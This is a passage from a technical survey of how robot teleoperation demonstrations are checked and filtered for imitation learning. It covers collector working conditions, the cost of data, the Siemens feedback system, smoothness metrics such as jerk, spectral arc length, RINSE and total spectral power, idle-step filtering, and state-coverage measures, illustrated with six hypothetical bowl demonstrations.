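Checks begin with the instructions collectors receive. The collectors in 钛媒体's interviews typically had one to three days of training, and one company shortened its course from two days to one. That company told workers to fold T-shirts, skirts and coats in different rooms and never to repeat a movement exactly. Such variety may suit a large general dataset, but in a small dataset for one task it could cause the failures that Sun and colleagues saw when the path or grasp angle varied. Other employers want repetition, and the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a teleoperator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

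After recording, someone has to check that the files are usable. The head of a collection team told 钛媒体 that one wrong parameter had made several hundred hours of recordings worthless. Some systems have the person recording do part of this check. *AoE* (Yang, 2026) describes a phone app in which users trim irrelevant or sensitive frames and must approve each clip before uploading it with its sensor data.

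Liang and colleagues had to run such checks on eight existing datasets. They corrected camera names, removed corrupted frames, and repaired or deleted instructions that were incomplete, corrupted or ambiguous. Where positions or actions were missing, they calculated them from the joint angles, and they converted all datasets to the same coordinate conventions. Automatic filters then removed faulty intervals or whole demonstrations in four cases:

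- The gripper moved or turned faster than a set limit.
- Consecutive timestamps were at least one second apart.
- The robot stood still for no useful reason, according to both its speed and the camera images.
- The robot was merely returning to its starting position at the end.

The filter for standing still has an exception for important events, because a robot may barely move its arm while closing its gripper. The filter would probably shorten the two-second pause in demonstration C. But demonstration E, where the gripper opens while carrying the bowl, could pass all four filters because the motion is smooth and continuous. Demonstration F could also pass, because its wrong instruction to use the drawer is complete and clear.

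Liang and colleagues also worked out each camera's position when a dataset didn't include it. Their software draws a virtual robot in the recorded pose and adjusts the virtual camera until the robot's outline matches the image. It also estimates any delay between the video and the joint data. When they trained a comparison model without converting 21% of the robot data to camera coordinates, success rates fell by one to two percentage points on all four simulated tests. They didn't compare training with and without the four filters in the main experiments, so the benefit of the filtering remains unclear.

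The success label comes next and can depend on a simple rule about the final scene, such as whether the bowl is on the plate. That rule would catch E, but it can't distinguish the shaky B or the hesitant C from A. A stricter rule might also require the arms to end in a safe position.

Human reviewers look for other faults, which often concern the video more than the action. A worker in Chongqing told 钛媒体 that reviewers checked her camera view, lighting and range of movement. Nearly all of experienced workers' recorded time counted, compared with 70% to 80% for beginners. Another company required at least three valid hours from an eight-hour shift and an accuracy of 85%. One worker there noticed that sloppy movements sometimes passed.

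Companies can report high pass rates while their customers remain dissatisfied. The retailer JD.com put the share of valid data in its collection project at 95%, according to Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots*. Robot makers told Yicai Global that the quality of data from their suppliers was inconsistent (*China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, 2026). The industry has no common quality standard, so data with a 95% pass rate at one company may be worse than data with an 85% pass rate at another.

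Workers usually lose time or money when a recording is rejected. The blog post *Robot training data is turning labor into infrastructure* cites a Los Angeles Times report that small errors at a company in India sometimes led to the deletion of 150 or 200 videos. Quotas measured in hours of valid recordings may also encourage slow work, because a three-minute demonstration earns more credit than a two-minute one. Slowness was one of the main faults in the recordings by the worst robomimic operators.

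### Working conditions and the cost of an hour

Collecting demonstrations has become a large, low-paid occupation. China has dozens of robot training centers, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026), which summarizes an earlier Rest of World investigation. A 22-year-old interviewed by 钛媒体 earned 120 yuan for an eight-hour day shift and left after a month with sore shoulders, wrists and neck. In India, thousands of factory workers wear body cameras, and DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that many fear surveillance and job loss.

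High turnover affects the data as well as the workers. Rest of World reports that JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years from 100,000 employees and 500,000 other people. If everyone contributed equally, each person would record less than 17 hours. The interviewed worker needed about a week to get used to the equipment, so many contributors might stop before they become skilled.

*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a July 2026 analysis in the newsletter *Inside China's Machine*, estimates the cost of a usable hour of teleoperation data, which depends on more than wages. It uses figures from AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker whose public dataset has 1,001,552 demonstrations totaling 2,976 hours, an average of 10.7 seconds each. AgiBot has at least one operator for each robot, and a reporter saw one busy station produce about 200 demonstrations a day, far more than the average robot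 in the building.

| Cost of one usable hour, in yuan | Busy station | Facility average |
|---|---|---|
| Data per robot per day | 36 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| Operator's pay | 265–416 | 1,431–2,244 |
| Robot | 473 | 2,555 |
| Total | 740–890 | 3,990–4,800 |

An hour of such data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan, so the facility's average cost per hour would imply a large loss. But that average is uncertain. The newsletter took AgiBot's output from press reports and used another manufacturer's robot price. It assumed that each robot lasts three years and that the public dataset contained nearly everything the facility had recorded. If AgiBot had many more recordings, the real cost per hour was lower.

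Cleaning raises the cost per hour again. Liang and colleagues kept 946,507 demonstrations from AgiBot's dataset, totaling 2,376 hours. That is 95% of the published demonstrations but only 80% of the published hours, so most of the lost time probably came from trimming. Each hour that remains therefore costs about a quarter more than an hour of the published data.

First-person video is cheaper to record. A mother in Shandong told Rest of World that she earned 20 yuan an hour for filming her housework. 易 reports the same base rate on the Mifeng platform, where only valid hours count and equipment rental costs 19 to 39 yuan a day. At that rate, four valid hours in a day would leave a worker with 41 to 61 yuan after rental.

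Processing footage may cost much more than filming it. EconoTimes reports that an hour of footage costs 500 to 700 yuan to process and about 100 yuan to film, but both numbers come from one unnamed expert who spoke to the newsletter ChinaTalk. According to 易, data recorded without a robot sell for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, which is too little to cover that processing. The expert may have meant footage prepared for a particular customer rather than nearly raw video.

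### The Siemens feedback system

Reviewers often find faults long after the operator has finished, and by then the operator may have repeated them many times. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) describe a Siemens system that gives operators written feedback after each demonstration. They tested it on a humanoid robot that operators controlled with a virtual-reality headset.

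The system uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to estimate progress every 2.5 seconds. The model receives the first image, a few recent frames, an ordered list of subtasks, and captioned images from an expert's demonstration. It returns the current subtask *i*, the percentage *c* of that subtask that is complete, a short explanation, and a warning if something looks wrong. For a task with *L* subtasks, overall progress is

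$$p = \frac{100}{L}\left((i-1)+\frac{c}{100}\right)$$

Progress is 37.5% halfway through the grasp, the second of four stages in the bowl task. If the operator loses hold of the bowl and has to reach for it again, progress falls and the system can flag the reversal.

Separate software checks the motion logs for jerky movement, stalls, rapid opening and closing of the gripper, and commands near the limits of the robot's range. Expert demonstrations of the same task set the threshold for each fault. The system matches each fault with the progress estimate closest in time, so a jerk at 20 seconds is identified as a jerk during the handover. A language model then turns this information into advice. After several failed handovers, for example, it recommended holding the object at its very edge to leave room for the other hand.

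The system also gives each demonstration a quality score from 0 to 10. Although Narayanan and colleagues want quality to reflect both progress and motion, their formula averages only the four motion measures. A smooth demonstration could therefore score well even if the bowl is dropped. Anyone who uses the score to select training data would need to check the progress record too.

The validation used 100 demonstrations in which the robot had to put a cylinder into a box. An expert reviewer counted 28 failures. The system caught 24 of them (86%) and wrongly flagged two successes. With only 28 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 69% to 94%. Most of the four misses came from blocked views or small differences in progress that the reviewer could judge better.

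This tested whether the system could recognize failure, which is easier than judging the quality of a successful demonstration. On quality, Narayanan and colleagues report only that the system and an expert mostly agreed on the causes of problems. They give one useful example of a successful handover where the motion logs showed both arms stretched almost to their limits, which was hard to see in the video.

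The system was also slower than the human reviewer, who took 15 seconds. It needed 43 seconds after a typical 50-second demonstration, or about 20 seconds if it started the analysis during recording. Its practical advantage is that an expert doesn't have to watch every operator.

In the pilot study, three novices each practiced one or both of two tasks. Task 1 was putting a cylinder into a box, and Task 2 was passing an object from one robot hand to the other and dropping it into a bin.

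| | Operator 1, Task 1 | Operator 3, Task 1 | Operator 1, Task 2 | Operator 2, Task 2 | Operator 3, Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Average time in seconds | 41.6 | 49.2 | 45.4 | 71.8 | 51.0 |
| Quality score | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Major errors | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Success rate | 93% | 80% | 67% | 53% | 87% |

Only Task 2 allows a comparison between people with and without feedback. Operator 3, who received feedback, had the best quality score and success rate but was slower than Operator 1. The two people without feedback had quality scores 2.6 points apart, while Operator 3 was only 1.2 points ahead of Operator 1. Operator 1 received feedback on the other task, which may have helped on this one.

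The success rate isn't an independent measure either. An attempt counted as successful if it had no more than three errors, and the system counted the errors. Operators who followed its advice could improve on these measures without producing better training data. Narayanan and colleagues didn't train a policy on the recordings, whereas Sun and colleagues trained policies on recordings from 20 novices and found a large improvement after guided practice.

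Narayanan and colleagues call their study exploratory, and its three participants are too few for firm conclusions. Recording 30 attempts per person gives a better estimate of each person's performance, but the comparison is still between three people. Even if feedback had no effect, the one person who received it on Task 2 would have had a one-in-three chance of performing best.

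## Inspecting the chosen actions

The easiest way to inspect a demonstration is to look only at its commands or movements, ignoring the camera images and the outcome. Each such measure takes a few lines of code and needs no trained policy, so a team can score thousands of recordings before training.

Some measures use the commands the operator sent, and others use the motion the robot's sensors recorded. Shaky commands can produce fairly steady motion because an arm has inertia and its controller may smooth the commands. Behavior cloning usually learns the commands, so a score computed from recorded motion can miss jitter that the policy will copy.

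### Stalls, gripper chatter and limits

The Siemens feedback system described by Narayanan and colleagues includes three measures that use commands. One is the share of near-zero actions:

$$f_{\text{static}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{\lVert a_t\rVert_2 < \theta\}$$

*T* is the number of steps, ‖a_t‖ is the size of the command at step *t*, and the term in braces equals 1 when that size is below the threshold θ. If demonstration C lasts 12 seconds at 30 steps per second, its two-second pause makes up 60 of 360 steps, or 17%. The Siemens system derives θ from the commands in the same recording. This suits slow tasks, but an operator who hesitates throughout also lowers the threshold.

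The measure treats a zero command as "don't move", which is correct only if commands are changes in position. If they are target positions, holding still means repeating the same target, so the code has to compare successive commands. Some datasets mix the two. In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for robot memory, the arm commands are changes but the gripper command is a target. An all-zero action therefore keeps the arm still but moves the fingers to a half-open position.

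*Gripper chatter* is the number of times per second that the gripper command switches between open and closed:

$$\rho_{\text{chat}} = \frac{1}{T_{\text{sec}}}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lvert b_{t+1}-b_t\rvert$$

Here *b* is 1 for closed and 0 for open, and T_sec is the duration in seconds. The table shows this calculation for three invented ten-second recordings with two commands per second.

| Demonstration | Gripper commands | Switches | Chatter per second | Time closed |
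|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 00000000111111110000 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 s |
| D, misses and recovers | 00000011001111110000 | 4 | 0.4 | 1 s, then 3 s |
| E, drops the bowl | 00000000111100000000 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 s |

D has twice as much chatter as A because it contains a second grasp, which is also what makes it useful. E has the same chatter as A. Its early release shows up only in the last column, so a reviewer would have to compare how long the gripper stayed closed across demonstrations. That check could wrongly flag a correct demonstration in which the plate was closer.

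*Saturation* is the share of commands that lie close to their minimum or maximum:

$$s = \frac{1}{T\,|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{i\in\mathcal{V}} z_{t,i}$$

The indicator z_{t,i} is 1 when dimension *i* of the command is within a set margin of a limit at step *t*, and 𝒱 is the set of dimensions that the measure includes. High saturation suggests that the operator had little room to correct the motion, but it may also occur when a confident operator crosses empty space at full speed. A gripper that accepts only "fully open" and "fully closed" is always at a limit, so with seven dimensions it would add 0.14 to every score unless the code excluded it.

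### Jerk, spectral arc length and action variance

*Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, the third derivative of position. Research on human movement has found that skilled reaches have low jerk, which is the main reason smoothness is used as a sign of skill. However, taking three derivatives greatly magnifies sensor noise and small, fast movements. A one-millimeter tremor at eight cycles per second has a peak jerk of about 127 m/s³, over 30 times that of an ideally smooth half-meter reach lasting two seconds.

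Raw jerk also depends heavily on speed. The Siemens system corrects for this with *log dimensionless jerk*, computed from the recorded joint motion **x**(t):

$$\text{LDLJ} = \log\left(\frac{T_{\text{sec}}^3}{v_{\max}^2}\int_0^{T_{\text{sec}}}\lVert \dddot{\mathbf{x}}(t)\rVert_2^2\,dt\right)$$

The jerkiness score is the logarithm of the integral of squared jerk, multiplied by the cube of the duration and divided by the square of the highest speed. Larger values mean jerkier motion. If an operator repeats exactly the same motion at half speed, jerk falls to an eighth and the integral of its square to a thirty-second. The cubed duration becomes eight times as large, and dividing by the squared speed contributes another factor of four, so the score doesn't change. But adding two seconds of stillness to a ten-second recording raises the score by 3 ln(1.2), or 0.55, even if the rest of the motion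 is perfect.

*Spectral arc length* comes from rehabilitation medicine, where clinicians use it to assess patients' reaching movements. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, apply it to the recorded speed of the robot's gripper. A Fourier transform splits the speed signal into frequencies f_k, and L_k is the logarithm of the amplitude at each one. The score is the length of the curve through these points, with a minus sign:

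$$\text{SAL} = -\sum_{k=1}^{T/2}\sqrt{(\Delta f_k)^2+(\Delta L_k)^2}$$

Here Δf_k and ΔL_k are the changes in frequency and log amplitude from the previous point to point *k*. A single clean reach has a spectrum that falls smoothly, so the curve is short and the score is close to zero. Hesitations and small corrections make the curve longer and more jagged.

Longer recordings also produce longer curves because they have more frequencies, and noise makes the curve jump a little at each one. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, measured this on robomimic's can task. The better operators averaged 143 steps and a curve length of 44.9, while the worse operators averaged 304 steps and a length of 100.4. The lengths per frequency were almost identical, at 0.63 and 0.66.

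Bassi compared the metrics by AUROC, the chance that a metric ranks a random good demonstration above a random faulty one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Spectral arc length reached 0.952, but the number of steps alone reached 0.957. Among recordings of similar length, spectral arc length fell to 0.628 and plain average jerk rose to 0.896. This comparison includes only seven demonstrations from the worse operators, but the same reversal appeared on the nut-and-peg task.

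*Action variance* can also describe a single recording, by measuring how far its commands spread around their average ā:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert a_t-\bar a\rVert_2^2$$

The spread of actions over a whole demonstration differs from the measure that Belkhale and colleagues used, which compares actions in similar states. Tremor raises the spread, but so does any task that requires moving left and then right, and a long stall lowers it. It also isn't clear whether a high value is good. One metric in Bedi's simulation gave widely spread commands a higher score, as a sign of useful exploration, and ranked nearly every perturbed demonstration above the clean ones.

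### RINSE

In *Learning from the Best* (first version, 2025), Kulkarni and colleagues use smoothness to select training data, with a method called RINSE (Ranking and INdexing Smooth Examples). They argue that jittery operators give different actions in similar states, which adds error that no policy can remove. But even perfectly smooth demonstrations can disagree with each other, for example by passing an obstacle on opposite sides.

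RINSE pairs spectral arc length with *trajectory-envelope distance*, which measures how far the recorded motion strays from a smoothed copy of itself. The software cuts the recording wherever the gripper opens or closes, so that the necessary abruptness of a grasp doesn't count as a fault. It then fits a smooth curve to each piece and averages the remaining gaps:

$$d_{\text{TED}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(t,s)\in P} d(z_t,\tilde z_s)$$

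Here z_t is a recorded gripper position and orientation, z̃_s is a point on the smooth copy, and *P* is the list of pairs that best aligns the recording with the copy in time.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained Diffusion Policy on the highest-ranked demonstrations. The first five rows of the table give robomimic simulation results averaged over three training runs, and the last four give results from tests on a real robot arm.

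| Task | Demonstrations kept | Lowest envelope distance | Best spectral arc length | Random subset | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, mixed operators | 50 of 300 | 75% | 72% | not tested | 76% |
| Square, better operators | 50 of 100 | 82% | 82% | not tested | 78% |
| Tool Hang, proficient operator | 100 of 200 | 58% | 71% | not tested | 63% |
| Transport, mixed operators | 50 of 300 | 46% | 55% | not tested | 39% |
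| Transport, better operators | 25 of 50 | 36% | 54% | not tested | 42% |
| Push Block | 150 of 200 | 80% | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Push Block | 100 of 200 | 88% | 84% | 59% | 68% |
| Push Block | 50 of 200 | 84% | 84% | 52% | 68% |
| Pick and Place | 40 of 80 | 76% | 68% | 55% | 76% |

In simulation, filtering demonstrations by spectral arc length worked better than training on all of them in four of five cases, while filtering by envelope distance did so in two. Filtering could therefore reduce performance for a team that doesn't know in advance which measure suits its task.

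The real-robot results come from 25 trials per policy, so the difference between 88% and 68% is 22 successes against 17, which could be chance. The comparison with random selection is stronger, because Kulkarni and colleagues trained on three random subsets of each size, and policies trained on subsets chosen by either smoothness measure beat all three at every size. In simulation, they also split the better operators' Square demonstrations in half by envelope distance. The policy trained on the half with the higher distances succeeded in 47% of rollouts, compared with 82% for the other half.

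The ranking clearly carries some information about which demonstrations help, but that information may not be about smoothness. Spectral arc length follows duration so closely that the natural comparison would be a policy trained on the shortest demonstrations, which Kulkarni and colleagues didn't test.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tried the scores inside two other methods. The first retrieves pieces of demonstrations from a larger collection, and re-ranking those pieces by envelope distance raised average success on ten simulated tasks from 40.6% to 46.2%, although success fell on three of them. The second, Re-Mix, learns how much to train on each of several datasets. Adding smoothness weights to it produced nearly the same dataset proportions as Re-Mix alone. The researchers take this as support for the scores, but the support is weak because both sets of proportions come mainly from the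 same Re-Mix calculation.

RINSE relies on failures having already been removed. Bassi tested what happens when they are left in, using 3,900 machine-generated attempts at the can task, of which 18.4% succeeded. All recordings had 150 steps, so duration couldn't affect the ranking. Spectral arc length had an AUROC of 0.454 for separating successes from failures, and envelope distance had 0.376, so failures tended to get the better score.

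One pair of recordings suggests why. In the successful attempt, the gripper made a large movement down to the can, which the smooth curve couldn't follow closely, so the envelope distance was 0.144. In the failed attempt, the gripper hovered in one place while opening and closing, and the distance was only 0.042. Bassi had to rebuild this measure from the published description, so the original code might give somewhat different scores. But selecting by envelope distance also did worse than random selection in Bassi's policy tests.

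### The power-spectrum metric

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, also use a Fourier transform, but they apply it to the gripper's recorded position and add up the power at every frequency:

$$W = \sum_{\Omega}\sum_{d=1}^{3}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_d(t)\,e^{-j\Omega t}\right|^2$$

The three values of *d* are the three directions in space. Corrections and oscillations add power at high frequencies, so Sojib and colleagues treat a low *W* as a sign of good quality.

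The formula doesn't actually measure roughness. By Parseval's theorem, a standard result about Fourier transforms, the power summed over all frequencies is

$$W = T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x(t)\rVert^2$$

The order of the positions doesn't affect this sum. Suppose one gripper moves steadily along a line through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and another goes back and forth through 0, 2, 1 and 3. The second has more power at the highest frequency, 16 instead of 4, but less at the middle frequencies, and *W* is 56 for both. Shifting the steady motion one unit further from the origin raises *W* to 120. Recording each of the original positions twice, as would happen with a slower operator, raises it from 56 to 224.

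Sojib and colleagues define power only up to a constant of proportionality. If their code divides by *T*, doubling the duration doubles *W* instead of quadrupling it, but the order of positions still doesn't affect *W*. Unless the code departs from the formula, for example by leaving out low frequencies, the metric mostly selects short recordings made close to the origin.

It nevertheless selected useful data. Sojib and colleagues trained diffusion policies on the half of each dataset with the lowest *W*. They used robomimic and Layman2, a dataset from 15 non-experts whose recordings are longer and contain more trial and error. The last column gives results for policies trained on the half with the best human quality labels.

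| Dataset and task | Policy input | All data | Half with lowest *W* | Half with best labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic, Can | State | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Robomimic, Square | State | 87% | 90% | 85% |
| Layman2, Can | State | 31% | 86% | 71% |
| Layman2, Square | State | 44% | 79% | 73% |
| Robomimic, Can | Images | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Robomimic, Square | Images | 87% | 85% | 90% |
| Layman2, Can | Images | 5% | 21% | 27% |
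| Layman2, Square | Images | 21% | 34% | 29% |

Sojib and colleagues didn't train policies on random halves of the demonstrations, but a random half would hardly beat the full dataset by 55 percentage points, so the ranking must explain most of the gain on Layman2. Duration is the most likely reason the ranking helps. Long recordings in that dataset often contain repeated attempts, and policies that learn from shorter ones may finish within the time limit more often. Sojib and colleagues compared *W* with jerk and path length as ways to rank demonstrations, but not with duration.

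In another test, five older adults each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, separately on each person's demonstrations. Keeping only the 60% with the lowest *W* raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%, and every participant's policy improved. Each rate comes from 20 rollouts, and the researchers again did not test a random subset for comparison. Ranking a dataset took about ten seconds, compared with five or six hours for two methods that train models first.

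### Idle steps and policies that freeze

If a policy outputs "no movement" and nothing else in the scene changes, it receives almost the same observation at the next step and is likely to output "no movement" again, whereas a wrong movement would at least bring the robot to a new state. A policy that always takes its most likely action can then stay still forever, as in the earlier example of demonstration C. In that example, a policy that samples its actions has a 2-in-62 chance of moving at each step, so it would wait about 31 steps on average, or one second.

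*OpenVLA* (2024) reports that, because of a recording error, every demonstration in the original version of BridgeData V2, a large public robot dataset, began with an all-zero action. A vision-language-action model trained on this data often predicted all-zero actions and froze. Removing the first step from every demonstration fixed the problem in most cases.

The developers couldn't retrain RT-2-X, another model that had learned from the uncorrected data. Its most likely action was often all zeros, so they made it use its second most likely action instead. This greatly improved its performance, but they suspected retraining on corrected data would have worked better.

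For LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, the same developers removed every step in which the arm barely moved or turned and the gripper's state didn't change. *Practice Makes Policies* (2026) describes a filter for recordings in which the robot waits for a vision-language model to decide what to do next. The filter removes a frame if no joint moves by more than 0.001 before the next frame. As written, the rule covers only the arm's seven joints, so it could also remove frames in which only the fingers move.

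Policies that carry out several actions at a time need a different rule. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses one for the DROID dataset, whose many idle steps come partly from its virtual-reality controls. *Training on DROID*, the documentation for the company's public training code, openpi, reports that filtering out these steps significantly improved performance, but gives no figures. The rule appears in *make new droid idle filter default*, an openpi code update from September 2025. It keeps stretches of at least 16 frames, about one second, with no more than seven idle frames in a row. Most DROID policies carry out eight actions before taking a new observation, so a policy that copies these stretches should move the robot at least once in each set of eight.

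Removing idle steps from demonstrations can also remove useful actions. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, studied nine simulated two-armed tasks in which people often paused or slowed down before a difficult grasp or insertion. When a policy was trained on the unfiltered data, 84.9% of its failed rollouts contained idling. Filtering out small actions and running 40 actions at a time instead of 20 reduced that share to 3.5%. But even with extensive tuning, such filtering often lowered the overall success rate, probably because small actions are common in the parts of a task that need precision.

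Chen and colleagues got better results by leaving the data unchanged and nudging the arms back toward their starting position whenever the policy got stuck. This raised the average success rate by 4.4 percentage points without retraining. Idling also occurred in 90% of failures on a real connector-insertion task, even though the demonstrations came from a trained policy and contained no pauses. They attribute this idling to differences between simulation and the real robot and to details that the cameras couldn't show. An idle filter can't fix either problem.

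Standing still can be the correct action. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) describes training examples in which the instruction is empty or meaningless and the robot should hold still. A filter that removes idle actions would delete these examples.

### Slow, careful motion and the six demonstrations

An operator inserting a connector into a socket has good reason to slow down, and the measures score slowness in contradictory ways. The table covers the case where an operator repeats exactly the same motion in twice the time.

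| Measure | Data it uses | Effect of taking twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Average jerk | Recorded motion | Falls to one eighth |
| Log dimensionless jerk | Recorded motion | None |
| Spectral arc length | Recorded speed | Gets worse when the recording contains noise |
| Total spectral power | Recorded positions | Two or four times as high, depending on scaling |
| Action variance | Commands | Falls to a quarter if commands are changes in position |
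| Gripper chatter | Commands | Halves |

Ranking demonstrations by average jerk therefore tends to keep slow ones, while ranking by spectral arc length tends to discard them. Neither method accounts for whether the task required care.

Smoothness is also a poor guide to success. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes robot rollouts with a bowl, scored for smoothness on the motion before first contact. The smoothest rollout succeeded in four seconds, and the least smooth succeeded in 15 seconds after repeated movements above the bowl. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) likewise treats RINSE's scores as a light filter for execution quality and recommends checking separately whether the robot completed the task.

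In the six bowl demonstrations, B's shaking hand raises jerk and action variance and usually worsens spectral arc length. C's pause raises the share of near-zero actions, and its extra two seconds also worsen log dimensionless jerk and spectral arc length. D's second grasp adds chatter and corrective movement, so D is likely to score worse than A on several of these measures, even though it shows a recovery.

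E usually passes because its motion is smooth and its gripper switches only twice. In Bedi's simulation, demonstrations with an early release tended to get better smoothness scores than clean ones. Checking when the gripper opens can reveal the fault, and so can replaying the commands in a simulator. OpenVLA's developers replayed 2,000 LIBERO demonstrations this way and removed 307 that didn't complete the task.

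F gets exactly the same scores as A on every measure, because its only fault is the written instruction.

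## Inspecting the visited states

State inspection compares positions, joint angles or camera images across demonstrations to find demonstrations that reached unusual states and states that no demonstration reached. If the recorded states include the bowl, they clearly show the fault in demonstration E, where the gripper continues to the plate while the bowl lies on the table. Measures of the commands usually miss this fault.

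### Heat maps, plots and starting positions

A heat map needs only the gripper's position at each step. Software lays a grid over the workspace, counts the steps in each square and colors the squares by count. Slow operators add more to the counts, and demonstration C's pause alone adds 60 to one square. Counting each demonstration at most once per square removes this effect.

*DROID* (2024), which introduced the dataset of the same name, plots one point per demonstration, at the position where the gripper first closes. The plot shows whether operators handled objects across the whole workspace or only in a small part of it. DROID's points are more widely spread than those of earlier datasets.

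In *Leveraging VR Robot Games to Facilitate Data Collection for Embodied Intelligence Tasks*, Zhang, Huang and Ye (2026) recorded 17 demonstrations of a simulated robot picking up trash and measured their coverage. They divided the range of each dimension into 20 bins and calculated the percentage of bins with at least one sample. Coverage was 95% for the body's joints, 88% for the robot's position in the room and 25% for wrist rotation.

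High percentages can mislead because this measure treats each dimension separately. A gripper that moves only along one diagonal of a table reaches all 20 bins from left to right and all 20 from front to back, so its coverage is 100% even though it has visited only 20 of the 400 squares. A bin also counts as filled if just one of the 26,882 steps in this dataset falls in it.

Camera images have too many dimensions for a grid. An *image encoder*, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features, makes them easier to compare. A method such as t-SNE then plots each list as a point in two dimensions, generally placing similar images close together. A separate cluster might reveal, for example, a day on which someone had knocked the camera out of place. The distances between clusters are unreliable, so a wide gap doesn't necessarily mean a large difference.

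Gaps in the starting positions are the easiest to fix, because the operator can move the bowl before the next recording. *EgoGuide* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people do this with a handheld gripper and a headset. The system compares the current wrist camera image, head camera image and gripper pose with the most similar ones already recorded, then displays three novelty scores from 0 to 100. The operator can rearrange the scene until the scores rise. The table gives the success rates of policies trained with and without this guidance.

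| Demonstrations | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a box | 25% → 30% | 40% → 65% | 50% → 95% | 70% → 100% |
| Sort two peppers | 0% → 0% | 10% → 50% | 15% → 60% | 50% → 75% |
| Put garlic in a drawer | 0% → 0% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 35% | 0% → 50% |

For the peppers, 200 guided demonstrations did as well as 400 unguided ones. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, but guided demonstrations never did worse than unguided ones. EgoGuide also lets operators start recording in the middle of a task, which may account for part of the improvement.

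### How features define nearness

All of these comparisons depend on how distance is measured. If two states differ by 10 centimeters in gripper position and 29 degrees in wrist angle, the differences are 0.1 in meters and 0.5 in radians, so the angle dominates unless the software rescales them. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation is a common remedy, but it magnifies noise in a sensor whose reading hardly changes.

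Image encoders respond to different features, so Xu and colleagues use DINOv2 for local appearance and geometry and CLIP for the objects and the type of scene. The two produce similarities on different scales, so EgoGuide converts them to percentiles. Percentiles are only relative, so if every recording starts from almost the same position, a start one centimeter away can still look highly novel.

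Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, use a diversity measure that makes the encoder's influence easy to calculate:

$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{u,v}\left[e^{-t\lVert u-v\rVert^2}\right]}$$

Here *u* and *v* are the features of two randomly chosen images, scaled to length one, and *t* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The result is 1 if all images are identical and close to 5 if they come in equal numbers from five very different kitchens, so it acts as a count of distinct scenes.

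With *t* = 20, which Xing and colleagues use in one comparison, the five kitchens have a diversity of 4.9 if the encoder places them 0.5 apart and 1.8 if it places them 0.2 apart. Diversity values are therefore comparable between datasets only if the encoder and *t* stay the same. Xing and colleagues use only the first image of each demonstration, so their measure can't detect a bowl that falls later.

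### Neighbors, averages and outliers

*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) describes exactly how to score whole demonstrations in three ways. Each method compares a demonstration with a reference set of clean ones.

| Measure | Input | Computation | Sign of an unusual demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | Mean, standard deviation and root mean square of the observations and commands | Average distance to the five closest clean demonstrations | Large distance |
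| Trajectory alignment | Average state trajectory | Cosine similarity to the average of the clean set | Low similarity |
| Isolation forest | Mean, spread, extremes and root mean square of the commands | Number of random splits needed to separate the demonstration from the others | Few splits |

An isolation forest can also use features of the states, although Bedi's version uses only commands. The method works because a random dividing line is more likely to separate a point far from the others than one with many close neighbors.

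Summaries such as the mean discard the order of events, so reaching for the bowl and then moving to the plate can give the same average position as the reverse trip. Summaries also depend on duration. In Bedi's data, the faulty recordings ran for 500 steps and the successful ones for about 325, and this difference alone made all three measures look perfect. Bedi therefore cut every recording to 324 steps before scoring.

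A clean reference set may not be available, because someone must already have checked it. In an earlier simulation, Bedi compared each demonstration with the average of the whole dataset, of which 40% was faulty. Suppose that halfway to the plate, the bowl is 10 centimeters above the table in 60 demonstrations and on the table in the other 40. The average height is 6 centimeters, so the clean demonstrations differ from it by 4 centimeters and the faulty ones by 6. The differences from a clean average would be 0 and 10 centimeters.

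Bedi suggests that comparison with close neighbors suffers less from this dilution, but this depends on the faults differing from each other. If 40 operators drop the bowl at the same place, each faulty recording has 39 close neighbors and looks normal.

### An error, a strategy or a recovery

Demonstrations D and E leave the common path. Suppose that in D the operator closes the gripper beside the bowl and raises the empty gripper 10 centimeters before noticing the miss. In E the gripper opens at the same height, halfway to the plate. The next table gives the distance from each of these moments to the nearer of two moments in demonstration A, when the open gripper hovers over the bowl and when it carries the bowl halfway to the plate. The fingers open 8 centimeters, and the halfway point is 15 centimeters from the bowl's starting position.

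| Features in the comparison | Distance for D | Distance for E |
|---|---|---|
| Heights of gripper and bowl | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Heights and finger opening | 8 cm | 0 cm |
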